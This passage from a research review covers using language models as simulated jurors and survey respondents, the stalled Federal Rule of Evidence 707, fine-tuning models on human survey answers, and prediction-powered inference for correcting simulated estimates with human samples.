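Results also depended on whether the models saw one transcript or two. When o1 saw two transcripts side by side that differed only in the defendant's job, it consistently rated the landscaper more likely to be guilty. When the models judged one transcript at a time, they rated the dentist more likely to be guilty, and this pattern did not differ reliably between models. Claude mostly refused to choose between paired transcripts. These differences between formats support Arbel's practice of showing each simulated subject only one version of a case.

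According to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*, Fraser's 752 mock jurors were university students, who are younger and better educated than most jurors. The gap between their verdicts and the models' might be smaller or larger with a more representative sample.

### Whether a defendant should speak

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether a defendant's own account helps the defence, using 20 recent models and more than 400,000 simulated decisions. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 deliberately borderline criminal cases, the defendants' emotional statements to the jury, and twelve juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and statements.

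Each simulated juror chose a verdict from a list of charges, with and without the statement. A legal expert had scored the charges for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime. The effect of a statement is the severity without it minus the severity with it, so a positive number means the statement made the verdict less severe.

Statements helped on average with five models and hurt with fifteen, with average effects ranging from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3. Models from the same company also differed. The effect was −0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, well below that for Gemini 3 Flash, and it was +0.33 for GPT-5 mini but −0.11 for GPT-5.5.

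Wu checked a sample of 25 cases with twelve US lay people.

| Source of the verdicts, 25 cases | Average effect of the statement | Statement led to a milder verdict | Statement led to a harsher verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve lay people | −0.29 | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.50 | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.50 | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.29 | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.65 | 10.3% | 15.2% |
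| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.87 | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 | −0.92 | 11.0% | 21.7% |

A defence team that relied on Gemini 3 Flash would have the defendant testify, while one that relied on Claude Opus 4.6 probably would not. The human figures don't clearly show which is right. With a few hundred judgements from twelve people, chance could easily produce the difference between 13.3% and 16.5%. The results also depend heavily on the choice of cases. Grok-4.3's average effect was +0.31 on all 500 cases but −0.31 on these 25. The human sample does cast doubt on Gemini 3 Flash's strongly favourable response, because people were at least as likely to become harsher as more lenient.

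DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human average almost exactly, but perhaps for the wrong reasons. Lay people tended to give milder verdicts when statements were more moving, but harsher ones when statements were more remorseful. People who became harsher often explained that they took remorse as a sign of guilt. The DeepSeek models tended to respond to remorse with milder verdicts. A lawyer who used them to rewrite a statement might therefore add expressions of remorse that hurt the defendant.

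The strongest influence in the simulation was the match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics. Wu left this factor out of the human analysis because nearly all twelve participants placed themselves near the political centre. Simulated conservatives gave harsher verdicts than simulated liberals with nearly every model. Earlier research on real jurors found a difference in the same direction, but the size of the simulated difference has not been checked. It may be too large, because survey simulations often exaggerate the effect of party, and GPT-5.4 wrote profiles that stated each juror's politics.

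### Commercial simulated jurors

In a 2025 analysis, Schweitzer and Salerno compared commercially available simulated jurors with human decisions in two cases. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes their conclusion that the predictions "differ widely from human decisions", from one another and "even within themselves".

The last of these faults is the easiest for a buyer to check. A lawyer can submit the same case twice, and if the two panels differ by more than chance would explain for panels of that size, the lawyer can see the problem without a human sample. Matching results would be weak evidence of accuracy, though, since a model with a strong bias can give the same wrong answer every time.

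Holland & Hart argues that language models can only guess at jurors' reactions because almost nobody has written online about the particular case. Survey experiments are evidence against a strict version of this argument, since GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of many effects in studies that were not yet public. But those studies measured average responses to short messages, and a trial has far more detail that could change the result.

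Companies that sell jury simulations have started to run their own demonstrations. *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) describes a live event in Nashville where a human mock jury and a simulated one received the same case materials. Yeykelis runs Viewpoints.ai, one of these companies. A single case can't establish an error rate, though it can show lawyers how the product works.

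### From one juror to a jury

All the studies with error figures measured individual judgements made without discussion, but a verdict in a US criminal trial generally requires every juror to agree. Even if each of twelve jurors independently had a 90% chance of favouring conviction at the outset, all twelve would favour it only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Most juries therefore have to resolve some disagreement, and studies of individuals do not show how they do it.

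Deliberation can also magnify errors in individual judgements. Suppose that jurors decide independently before deliberating and that whichever side starts with a majority usually wins. At the 49% conviction rate of Fraser's human participants, 36% of twelve-person juries would start with at least seven votes to convict. At the models' 21% rate, only about 0.5% would, so simulated juries would almost never convict.

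A separate problem is that simulated jurors' ratings can vary too little. Jurors who all give nearly the same rating, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did, have nothing to deliberate about.

Some developers let several models talk to each other instead. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina's law school staged a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors and law students as lawyers and witnesses. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that the defendant was a Black 17-year-old accused of helping a robber by standing behind the victim. At first, ChatGPT leaned toward conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted to acquit.

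Professor Joseph Kennedy based the trial on a juvenile case in which he had defended the accused. The judge in that case convicted, and an appeal court upheld the decision. Because the real decision came from one judge and the simulation ran only once, the comparison doesn't show that the models judged wrongly or that a jury would have convicted. The models' first opinions did not determine their verdict, and a study that recorded only those opinions would have reported a split.

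The models also discussed the case differently from a jury. Eisha Jain, another law professor at the school, pointed out that jurors talk about their own experience, such as decisions they made at 15, while the models exchanged legal arguments. She also doubted that the models would consider jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they think guilty because they object to the prosecution. These differences would matter even if each model's private rating matched a real juror's. None of the published studies covered here tests simulated deliberation against the discussions and verdicts of a large number of human juries.

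### Simulated jurors and the US rules of evidence

Lawyers mostly want simulated jurors for preparation, such as choosing which argument to lead with. The rules of evidence don't apply to that use, but they do if a party wants to present simulated opinion in court, for example to show how consumers understand an advertisement.

Under the existing federal rules, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool has to show that it is reliable. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, identifies a gap in the rules when the witness is not an expert. In Bellin's example, a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, and no evidence rule squarely prevents that testimony. The same gap might exist for a non-expert witness who simply reported the answers of a chatbot's simulated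 consumers.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, as quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony, if that standard would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. The draft exempts the output of basic scientific instruments.

The proposal has stalled. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant, arguing that the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

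In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

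## Training a model on human answers

Most of the simulations described so far used models as their developers released them. A researcher with survey data can also fine-tune a model, which here means training it further on real people's answers. This usually requires an open-weight model, and most of the models in these studies had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The practical question is whether a small fine-tuned model beats a larger one that has not been fine-tuned.

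### What the model learns from

In the simplest design, each training example combines a question, a group and the distribution of that group's answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses examples built from the World Values Survey. In one, the model is asked how interested in politics someone from Andorra would say they are. The target is the real Andorran result: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all.

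The researchers compute the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, from the model's rescaled token probabilities for the option letters. The loss is KL(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the human distribution and *q* the model's, and it is zero only when the two are the same. If the model starts at 10/60/20/10, the loss is about 0.23. Each training step then changes the score behind each letter in proportion to the gap between *q* and *p*, so the second option's score falls (60% for the model against 29% for humans) and the fourth option's rises (10% against 28%).

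Many of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Training this way takes far fewer computing resources.

### Training on shares or on the most common answer

The choice of target also matters for the Andorran question, where "somewhat interested" is the most common answer but leads "not very interested" by only 0.7 percentage points. If the target is the most common answer alone, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives that answer, and it is lowest when *q* is 1. The model's distribution would then have a total variation distance of 0.71 from the real answers, compared with 0.10 for an even split across the four options.

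Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained the base model Llama 2 7B on US opinion polls, using either the most common answer to each question or the share of respondents who gave each answer. On polls the model had not seen, the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the respondents' was 0.173 without training, 0.163 after training on the most common answers, and 0.106 after training on the shares. Training on the most common answers therefore helped little, and the Mistral-7B juror model has the same weakness.

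A model can also learn how often people give each answer by training on individual answers. If 29% of the examples for a question have one answer and 28% have another, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those shares. Suh and colleagues repeated each answer in proportion to its frequency and got an error of 0.107, almost the same as when they trained on the shares directly.

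However, training a model on survey data does not guarantee that its answers will vary as people's do. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the World Values Survey gave the same answer to one question for every simulated respondent. That answer was right 79% of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the lack of variation.

### New groups, new topics and new surveys

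To rule out memorisation, researchers test on questions, groups or whole surveys left out of training. Suh and colleagues trained on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups such as Republicans or people living in the South. They tested on about 500 questions from held-out Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

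| Model | Pew, untrained | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, untrained | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |

Every trained model matched the public's answers more closely than every untrained one, even when the trained model had 7 billion parameters and the untrained one had 70 billion. Training nearly eliminated the difference between model sizes on the Pew questions, but the largest model kept a clear lead on the General Social Survey. This suggests that size helps more when the test differs more from the training data. All the models still had errors far above the roughly 0.03 produced by resampling the human respondents.

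The gains extended to groups outside the training data. For the 22 training groups, training Llama 2 7B closed 47% of the gap between its original error and the error of a human resample. For other groups, such as people aged 18 to 29, it closed 43%. The model also learned to use the group label. Although the training data included only two education groups, the trained model's answers for six levels of education differed in roughly the way real people's do, which was not true before training.

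The gain varied more by topic. On a Pew survey about trust in science, the same model's error fell from 0.159 to 0.053, but on one about guns it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145. None of the training surveys was mainly about guns, while one was about Covid, scientists and religion.

In a harder test, Cao and colleagues trained on 150 questions in 46 countries, then tested on other questions, on African countries and on middle-income countries. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. After this training, the average score of the post-trained Llama 3 8B rose from 0.613 to 0.823. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions, even in familiar countries.

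The trained model still scored 0.786 when the country in each test prompt was replaced with a random one, so about four-fifths of its gain did not depend on knowing the country. It had mostly learned what answers to such questions tend to look like anywhere. With or without training, the models' answers differed less between countries than real people's do.

When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the trained model's average score fell from 0.823 to 0.782. The model had therefore probably learned something about the position of the options, though most of the gain remained.

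### Training on experiments

Experiments offer a different kind of training data because they record how answers change with a treatment. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. They trained two post-trained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to predict each participant's answer from a demographic profile and the text the participant saw. They tested the models on 40 experiments left out of training.

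| Source of the answers | Wasserstein distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.219 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.153 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2 |
| Even split | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| Resample of the real participants | 0.125 | |

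Training cut the two models' errors by 30% and 26% compared with their untrained versions. The trained models' errors were 12% and 13% lower than GPT-4o's, but only 5% and 6% lower when GPT-4o had five example answers in its prompt. Their advantage over GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is narrow, but they are much smaller.

Individual accuracy fell in both models even as the distributions improved, probably because answers near the middle of the scale score better on this measure. GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.192 for people and 0.195 for the trained Llama model.

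Kolluri and colleagues also trained the model to prefer a participant's real answer to the answer of someone with a different profile. This raised Qwen's accuracy to 74.0, the highest in the test, but its distance of 0.181 was worse than GPT-4o's. Researchers therefore have to decide which measure matters before choosing a training method.

Centaur, a better-known model of this type, is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It scored 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 16.56 for the ordinary post-trained version of the same base model. Hu and colleagues report that both models did better than the base model, the post-trained version mainly on questions where people agree and Centaur mainly on questions where they disagree.

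Neither score is high; Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 without any special training on human answers. Many of Centaur's training tasks were laboratory choices, while SimBench contains many opinion surveys, so the result also suggests that learning how people behave in the laboratory helps only modestly in predicting their poll answers.

### Learning from a small human sample

Many researchers have a few hundred or a few thousand answers to the question they care about, and want a better estimate than those answers give on their own. Fine-tuning a model on the answers helps only if the model's estimate is more accurate than the one calculated directly from them.

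Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, made that comparison on five large surveys. They drew between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents at random for training and treated the full survey as the truth. Each group was defined by five or six traits, so many groups had few respondents in the sample. When a group has ten respondents and opinion is evenly split, the sample share has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

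Ordinary fine-tuning on response distributions brought Qwen3 4B much closer to the full survey, cutting its Wasserstein distance from 0.808 to 0.121. But the sample the researcher already had was almost as close, at 0.135. Across the five surveys, the fine-tuned model was closer to the full survey than the sample was for only 48% to 63% of groups.

Distribution Shift Alignment adds a second stage. It compares pairs of groups that differ in one trait, such as urban and rural residents who are otherwise alike, and estimates how the answers shift from one group to the other at each point of the distribution. Pooling all such pairs makes the estimate steadier than the figures for any single small group. The model then learns to predict a small group's answers by applying the shift to a larger group's answers.

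The method cut the error to 0.106 and was more accurate than the sample alone for 94% to 99% of groups. It needed 53% to 69% fewer respondents to reach the same accuracy as the sample alone. The gain was marginal when the sample was already large.

The method assumes that a trait shifts opinion by about the same amount in every group. That is plausible, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the effects of traits roughly add up among real people. But an ordinary regression can use the same pattern without a language model, and the paper does not compare its method with one, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the language model.

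### A pilot of 74 people

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was a much smaller study. It used a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The team trained Qwen3 8B on the answers of 74 respondents and predicted those of the other 1,392. The main outcome was discernment, a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

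They measured three kinds of fidelity.

- Structural fidelity compares how strongly 12 traits, such as age and trust in intuition, correlate with discernment among real and simulated people. A score of 1 is a perfect match in both direction and size.
- Marginal fidelity is the earth mover's distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment.
- Individual fidelity is the correlation between each person's real and simulated discernment.

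| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt, all claims at once, with five people's answers | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, writes its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, with a classification layer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

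The classification layer is a small addition that outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of a text answer. The fine-tuned model came first on all three measures when it had this layer, but fine-tuning without the layer did worse than asking about one claim at a time. Only the lead on marginal fidelity is clear, because the confidence intervals for the other two measures overlap with those of the one-at-a-time prompt. The study also used a single pilot sample of 74 people and a single training run, so a different sample might change the order.

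The best model still explained only about 14% of the variation between people in discernment. Its structural fidelity also varied by political group, at 0.86 for independents, 0.73 for liberals and 0.40 for conservatives, though the interval for the 215 conservatives runs from 0.00 to 0.65. Training on the pilot answers also means they can no longer be used for calibration.

### How much of the gain survives

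In all the studies, fine-tuning helps less as the test data become less like the training data. The table shows how much ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error, measured by the Wasserstein distance for the experiments and the US polls and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the World Values Survey.

| New in the test | Model | Cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments within known experiments | Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 65% |
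| Outcome questions within known experiments | Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 44% |
| Whole experiments | Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 30% |
| Countries, World Values Survey | Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 66–68% |
| Questions, World Values Survey | Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 46% |
| Countries, World Values Survey | Llama 3 8B, base | 39–44% |
| Questions, World Values Survey | Llama 3 8B, base | 8% |
| Pew surveys | Llama 2 7B, base | 39% |
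| General Social Survey | Llama 2 7B, base | 41% |

The 65% for new treatments is less impressive than it looks because many treatments move answers only slightly. A program that copied the answers from the experiment's other conditions might also do well, but Kolluri and colleagues do not report that baseline.

The World Values Survey results suggest that much of the gain on new questions came from undoing post-training. The base model started much closer to the human answers and improved by only 8%. Suh and colleagues got far larger gains from base models, perhaps because they trained on 3,229 questions instead of 150. But training on a random quarter of their data gave 72% to 78% of the full gain, so adding more questions has diminishing returns.

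*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test, suggests that fine-tuning improves the spread of a model's answers more than its ranking of questions by average answer. Two fine-tuned models ranked 22 questions no better than the model without fine-tuning did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.64, against 0.71). Their average variance was 0.09, compared with 0.10 for people and 0.06 for the model without fine-tuning. But the full distributions of their answers still differed significantly from the human ones on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

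A model can also match the distribution of answers to each question without making each simulated person's answers consistent with one another. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) compared fine-tuning on one question at a time with a method that generates a person's answers in sequence. Fine-tuning usually matched each question's distribution better but captured the relationships between a person's answers less well.

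### When a smaller trained model wins

A smaller trained model is most likely to do well when the researcher has human answers to the same question from other groups or conditions, or to many similar questions. Model size matters little when the training data include the same question. After Distribution Shift Alignment, Qwen3 32B was only 3% more accurate than the 4B version on questions in the training data, but 12% more accurate on new questions.

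None of these studies compared a fine-tuned model with the strongest models of late 2026. They can be roughly compared using the measure from Bang and colleagues, which expresses a model's accuracy as the number of people in an equally accurate sample. An even split across the answers scores 4. In the test by Suh and colleagues, Llama 3 70B scored about 7 before fine-tuning, which matches what Bang and colleagues found for other open-weight models. Fine-tuning raised its score to about 14 on the Pew questions and 19 on the General Social Survey. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B scored 11 or 12. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 23 without fine-tuning on human answers, on a harder and more international set of questions.

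The conversion is loose because the two studies measure distance differently, but it suggests that for a new question about the US public, asking a frontier model for percentages is probably better than fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when a study needs separate simulated people whose answers vary realistically, because prompted models reproduce that variation badly. An open-weight model also stays the same until the researcher changes it, so a provider's update will not affect a second run next year.

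## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

A researcher with a few hundred human answers can also use them to measure the model's error without changing the model. The main method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. Papers on simulated surveys often call the correction "rectification".

The method needs two groups of people. A small group of *n* people answer the real question, and the model answers for each of them too. For a much larger group of *N* people, the researcher has only profiles, for example from a census file, so only the model answers. If *Y* is a real answer and *f* a simulated one, the estimate of the population's average is

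mean(*Y*) + λ × [mean of *f* over *N* − mean of *f* over *n*].

λ (lambda) sets how much weight the simulated answers get. At λ = 0, the estimate is just the human average.

Suppose 52% of 200 people say yes to a question. The model's simulated answers are 70% yes for the same 200 people and 68% yes for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 + (68 − 70) = 50%.

The model overstated support by 18 points among the 200 people whose answers the researcher could check, so its 68% becomes 50%. Equivalently, these people's profiles suggest that they are about two points more favourable than the population, so the human figure falls from 52% to 50%. The second reading explains the extra precision, because some samples contain slightly too many supporters by chance and the model can detect part of that imbalance.

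Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that prediction-powered inference (PPI) with λ = 1 is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976. The version with an adjustable λ is their generalized regression estimator, in which λ is the slope of a regression of real answers on simulated ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also relates PPI to control variates, a standard technique for reducing noise in an estimate.

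### Why the model's errors cancel

If both groups are random samples from the same population, the model's average has the same expected value in each, so the bracketed term in the formula is zero on average, however inaccurate the model is. A model that added 30 points to everyone's support would raise both averages by 30 and leave the estimate unchanged.

The cancellation requires both groups to represent the target population, after weighting if necessary. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, warn that it can fail when the two files measure people's traits differently. If the survey records household income and the census file records personal income, the 10,000 people will look poorer than the 200. This will shift the model's answers for them, and therefore the estimate, even though the two groups hold the same opinions. The method also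 doesn't correct a human sample that misses part of the population.

The model and the prompt also have to be the same for both groups. If a provider updates the model between the two runs, any change in its answers will look like a difference between the groups.

Finally, the researcher must not correct the simulator with the same human answers used to build it. In Choi and colleagues' Korean survey on COVID-19 claims, the model fine-tuned on 74 people's answers, without the classification layer, put the average rating of false claims at 1.57, when the real average was 2.04. Correcting it with the same 74 people moved the estimate only to 1.58. A model that has memorised people's answers makes no error on them, so those answers can't be used to correct its errors on other people. Trying ten prompts and keeping the one that best fits the human sample is a milder version of the same mistake.

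The model may have seen published results for the question during training, but Hullman and colleagues note that calibration only requires that the model did not learn from the samples used in the calculation. Memorised percentages from old polls make uncorrected simulations look more accurate than they are but do not bias a corrected estimate.

These guarantees hold on average over many samples, but any one sample can still be misleading. Choi and colleagues corrected four prompting methods whose uncorrected averages for the false claims ranged from 1.77 to 2.06. After correction, all four averages were 2.11 or 2.12, presumably close to the average among the 74 people. The correction greatly improved the worst method's average but worsened another that had started at 2.02, almost exactly right. The researcher could not have known this in advance, because only the full survey showed which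 method was nearly right.

### What a better model adds

The value of a model here depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between real and simulated answers across people. Let σ*Y* be the standard deviation of the real answers and σ*f* that of the simulated ones. When *N* is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(σ*Y*² − 2λρσ*Y*σ*f* + λ²σ*f*²) / *n*.

With the human answers alone, it is σ*Y*²/*n*. The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ*Y*/σ*f*, and putting that value into the formula gives

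σ*Y*²(1 − ρ²) / *n*.

This is the variance of an ordinary sample of *n*/(1 − ρ²) people, which is therefore the effective sample size. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) state in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that the number of human answers a study needs falls by a fraction of about ρ², which is the same rule in reverse. When *N* is not so large, the effective sample size is *n* / (1 − ρ² × *N*/(*n* + *N*)).

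| Correlation ρ | 200 human answers plus a very large simulated group | 200 human answers plus 1,000 simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 207 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 253 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 429 |

The gain is small unless the correlation is high, because the formula squares the correlation. A poor choice of λ can make the estimate less precise than using the human sample alone. If real and simulated answers have equal variance and ρ is 0.2, setting λ to 1 multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1.6, so the 200 people give only as much precision as 125 would without the correction. Under the same equal-variance condition, λ = 1 helps only when ρ is above 0.5.

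A model can match a population's totals and still add nothing to a human sample. If it answers "yes" for the right share of people but picks which people at random, ρ, the correlation between its answers and theirs, is zero. A model that says "yes" for everyone also adds nothing, however often it is right, because its answers don't vary. On an evenly split question, a model that is right about 70% of people on each side has a ρ of 0.4, so 200 people plus the model give about as much precision as 238 people without it. A model that is 18 points too high for everyone can still be very useful if it gets the differences between people right.

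For calibration, it is better to ask the model for each person's probability of a yes, or to average many draws, than to use a single yes or no, because a single random draw adds noise unrelated to the real person. Suppose half of a population has profiles with a 70% chance of a yes, the other half has profiles with a 30% chance, and the model estimates these chances correctly. If the researcher uses the probabilities as the simulated answers, ρ is 0.4 and 200 people give as much precision as 238 would without the model. If the model instead gives each person a single yes or no, drawn with the right probability, the simulated answers vary as much as real ones, but ρ falls to 0.16 and the 200 people give only as much precision as 205 would.

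The gain from adding a model's simulated answers to a human sample depends on how well the model tells one person from another. Bang and colleagues found Claude Fable 5.2 worth 23 respondents on its own, but adding it to 200 human answers does not make them worth 223.

### Tests on real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three questions. One came from a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, and the goal was to estimate their average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories. For the other two, from Pew's American Trends Panel, 691 people said how their standard of living compared with their parents' at the same age, and 643 said how well Supreme Court justices keep their own politics out of major decisions.

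The simulators were GPT-4o mini and three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team prompted them with demographic traits or with a persona written from each respondent's past answers. The team also fine-tuned the open-weight models on earlier waves of the survey or on the opinion polls that Suh and colleagues collected. The correction used 100 human answers, and the table shows averages over the three questions.

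| Simulation method | Error without correction | Error, λ = 1 | Error, best λ | Change in effective sample, λ = 1 | Change in effective sample, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | −32% | +4% |
| Persona from past answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | −36% | +7% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | −37% | +2% |
| Fine-tuned on other polls | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | −43% | +1% to 2% |

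Most of the drop from 56% to about 4% came from the 100 people's answers. The best λ averaged 0.15 on the diet question, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human average. If answers to the living-standards question have a standard deviation of about 1.2, the average of 100 people alone has a standard error of about 4% of the true mean. The change in effective sample size is a fairer measure of what the models added.

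That gain was small. The largest was 14%, on the diet question with personas, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. Gains of 1% or 2% are hard to distinguish from zero, because even a useless model's answers correlate by chance with those of 100 people. The square of that correlation averages about 0.01, which gives a gain of about 1%.

On the diet question, a model's uncorrected error was a poor guide to the gain it gave. With personas, Mistral was off by 90% and gave the largest gain, 26%. Qwen was off by 35% but gave a gain of only 3%. GPT-4o mini had the smallest error, 17%, and gave a gain of 22%.

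Krsteski and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to get the lowest error and personas to need the fewest human answers. This distinction seems doubtful because the corrected estimate is unbiased in theory, so a more precise method should also have a smaller error on average. The differences between 2.8% and 5.4% are probably due in large part to chance.

Wei and Zhu ran a much broader test with 83 questions, 46 from a US health survey with 78,132 respondents and 37 from the 2022 General Social Survey, which had 3,544. The profiles for *N* came from more than three million census records. They compared language models with an ensemble of ordinary statistical and machine-learning models, which they trained either on earlier waves of each survey or on other respondents in the same wave. The table gives the increase in effective sample size.

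| Source of the predictions | Health, averages | Opinions, averages | Health, regression coefficients | Opinions, regression coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, earlier waves | 12.2% | 7.5% | 5.6–8.3% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Ensemble, same wave | 9.8% | 6.5% | 3.8–5.8% | 1.0–2.1% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.3–0.7% | 1.3–3.3% |

For the General Social Survey, a 2.8% gain is equivalent to adding about 100 respondents. The coefficients measure how a trait such as education relates to an answer when the other traits stay fixed. Gains for coefficients were mostly smaller because a model can predict who says yes without accurately predicting how much of the difference comes from education.

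The language models were GPT-5 and smaller models such as GPT-5-mini, so newer ones might do better. The estimator Wei and Zhu describe has no λ, and adding and adjusting one might raise the language models' gains. But both kinds of model were given only the traits that the census records, such as age, race, education, occupation and income. People with identical profiles still disagree, and no model can predict that disagreement from the profile. An ensemble trained on more than six million health records gained only 12%, and it is probably close to the limit that those traits allow.

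A more capable model can therefore help only to a limited extent unless the profiles also improve. Adding earlier answers or interviews to the profiles would raise ρ, but the researcher would need them for the *N* people as well. A company with a standing panel may have such records, but a census file doesn't include them.

Language models still have an advantage when a question is new and little training data exists. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, while the ensemble reached 0.33 with 100 training answers and 0.46 with 1,000. By the formula, a correlation of 0.44 gives a sample of 200 people the precision of about 249, and the researcher can use all 200 for the correction because none are needed for training.

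### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Fine-tuning can raise ρ, but answers used for training are no longer available for the correction. Krsteski and colleagues tested this trade-off on the diet survey with 1,000 human answers, averaging over 100 runs. The error was lowest when they used 20% of the answers for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. Using 80% for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in efficiency, but with more error and much more uncertainty. They advise keeping 60% to 80% of the answers for correction.

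This follows from the formula. If 200 of 1,000 answers go to training, the remaining 800 match the original 1,000 only if the trained model has a ρ² of at least 0.2, or a correlation of about 0.45. If 800 go to training, the remaining 200 need a correlation of about 0.89, far higher than any in these tests. Even with a large percentage gain, those 200 would therefore give a less precise estimate than the original 1,000.

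The pilot by Choi and colleagues illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. Their best fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. With 74 fresh human answers, the model would give an estimate about as precise as one from 86 people. But the team would have needed 148 people in total, and a plain average of all 148 would have been more precise.

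Cross-fitting avoids this choice. The researcher splits the human sample into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every person has a prediction from a model that was not trained on their answer. A final model trained on everyone then predicts the *N* people. Wei and Zhu used this procedure for the ensemble trained on a single wave. They caution that the usual confidence intervals are then valid only under extra conditions, including close agreement between the five partial models and the final one.

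### Other forms of calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three forms of statistical calibration. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human average and adjusts it.

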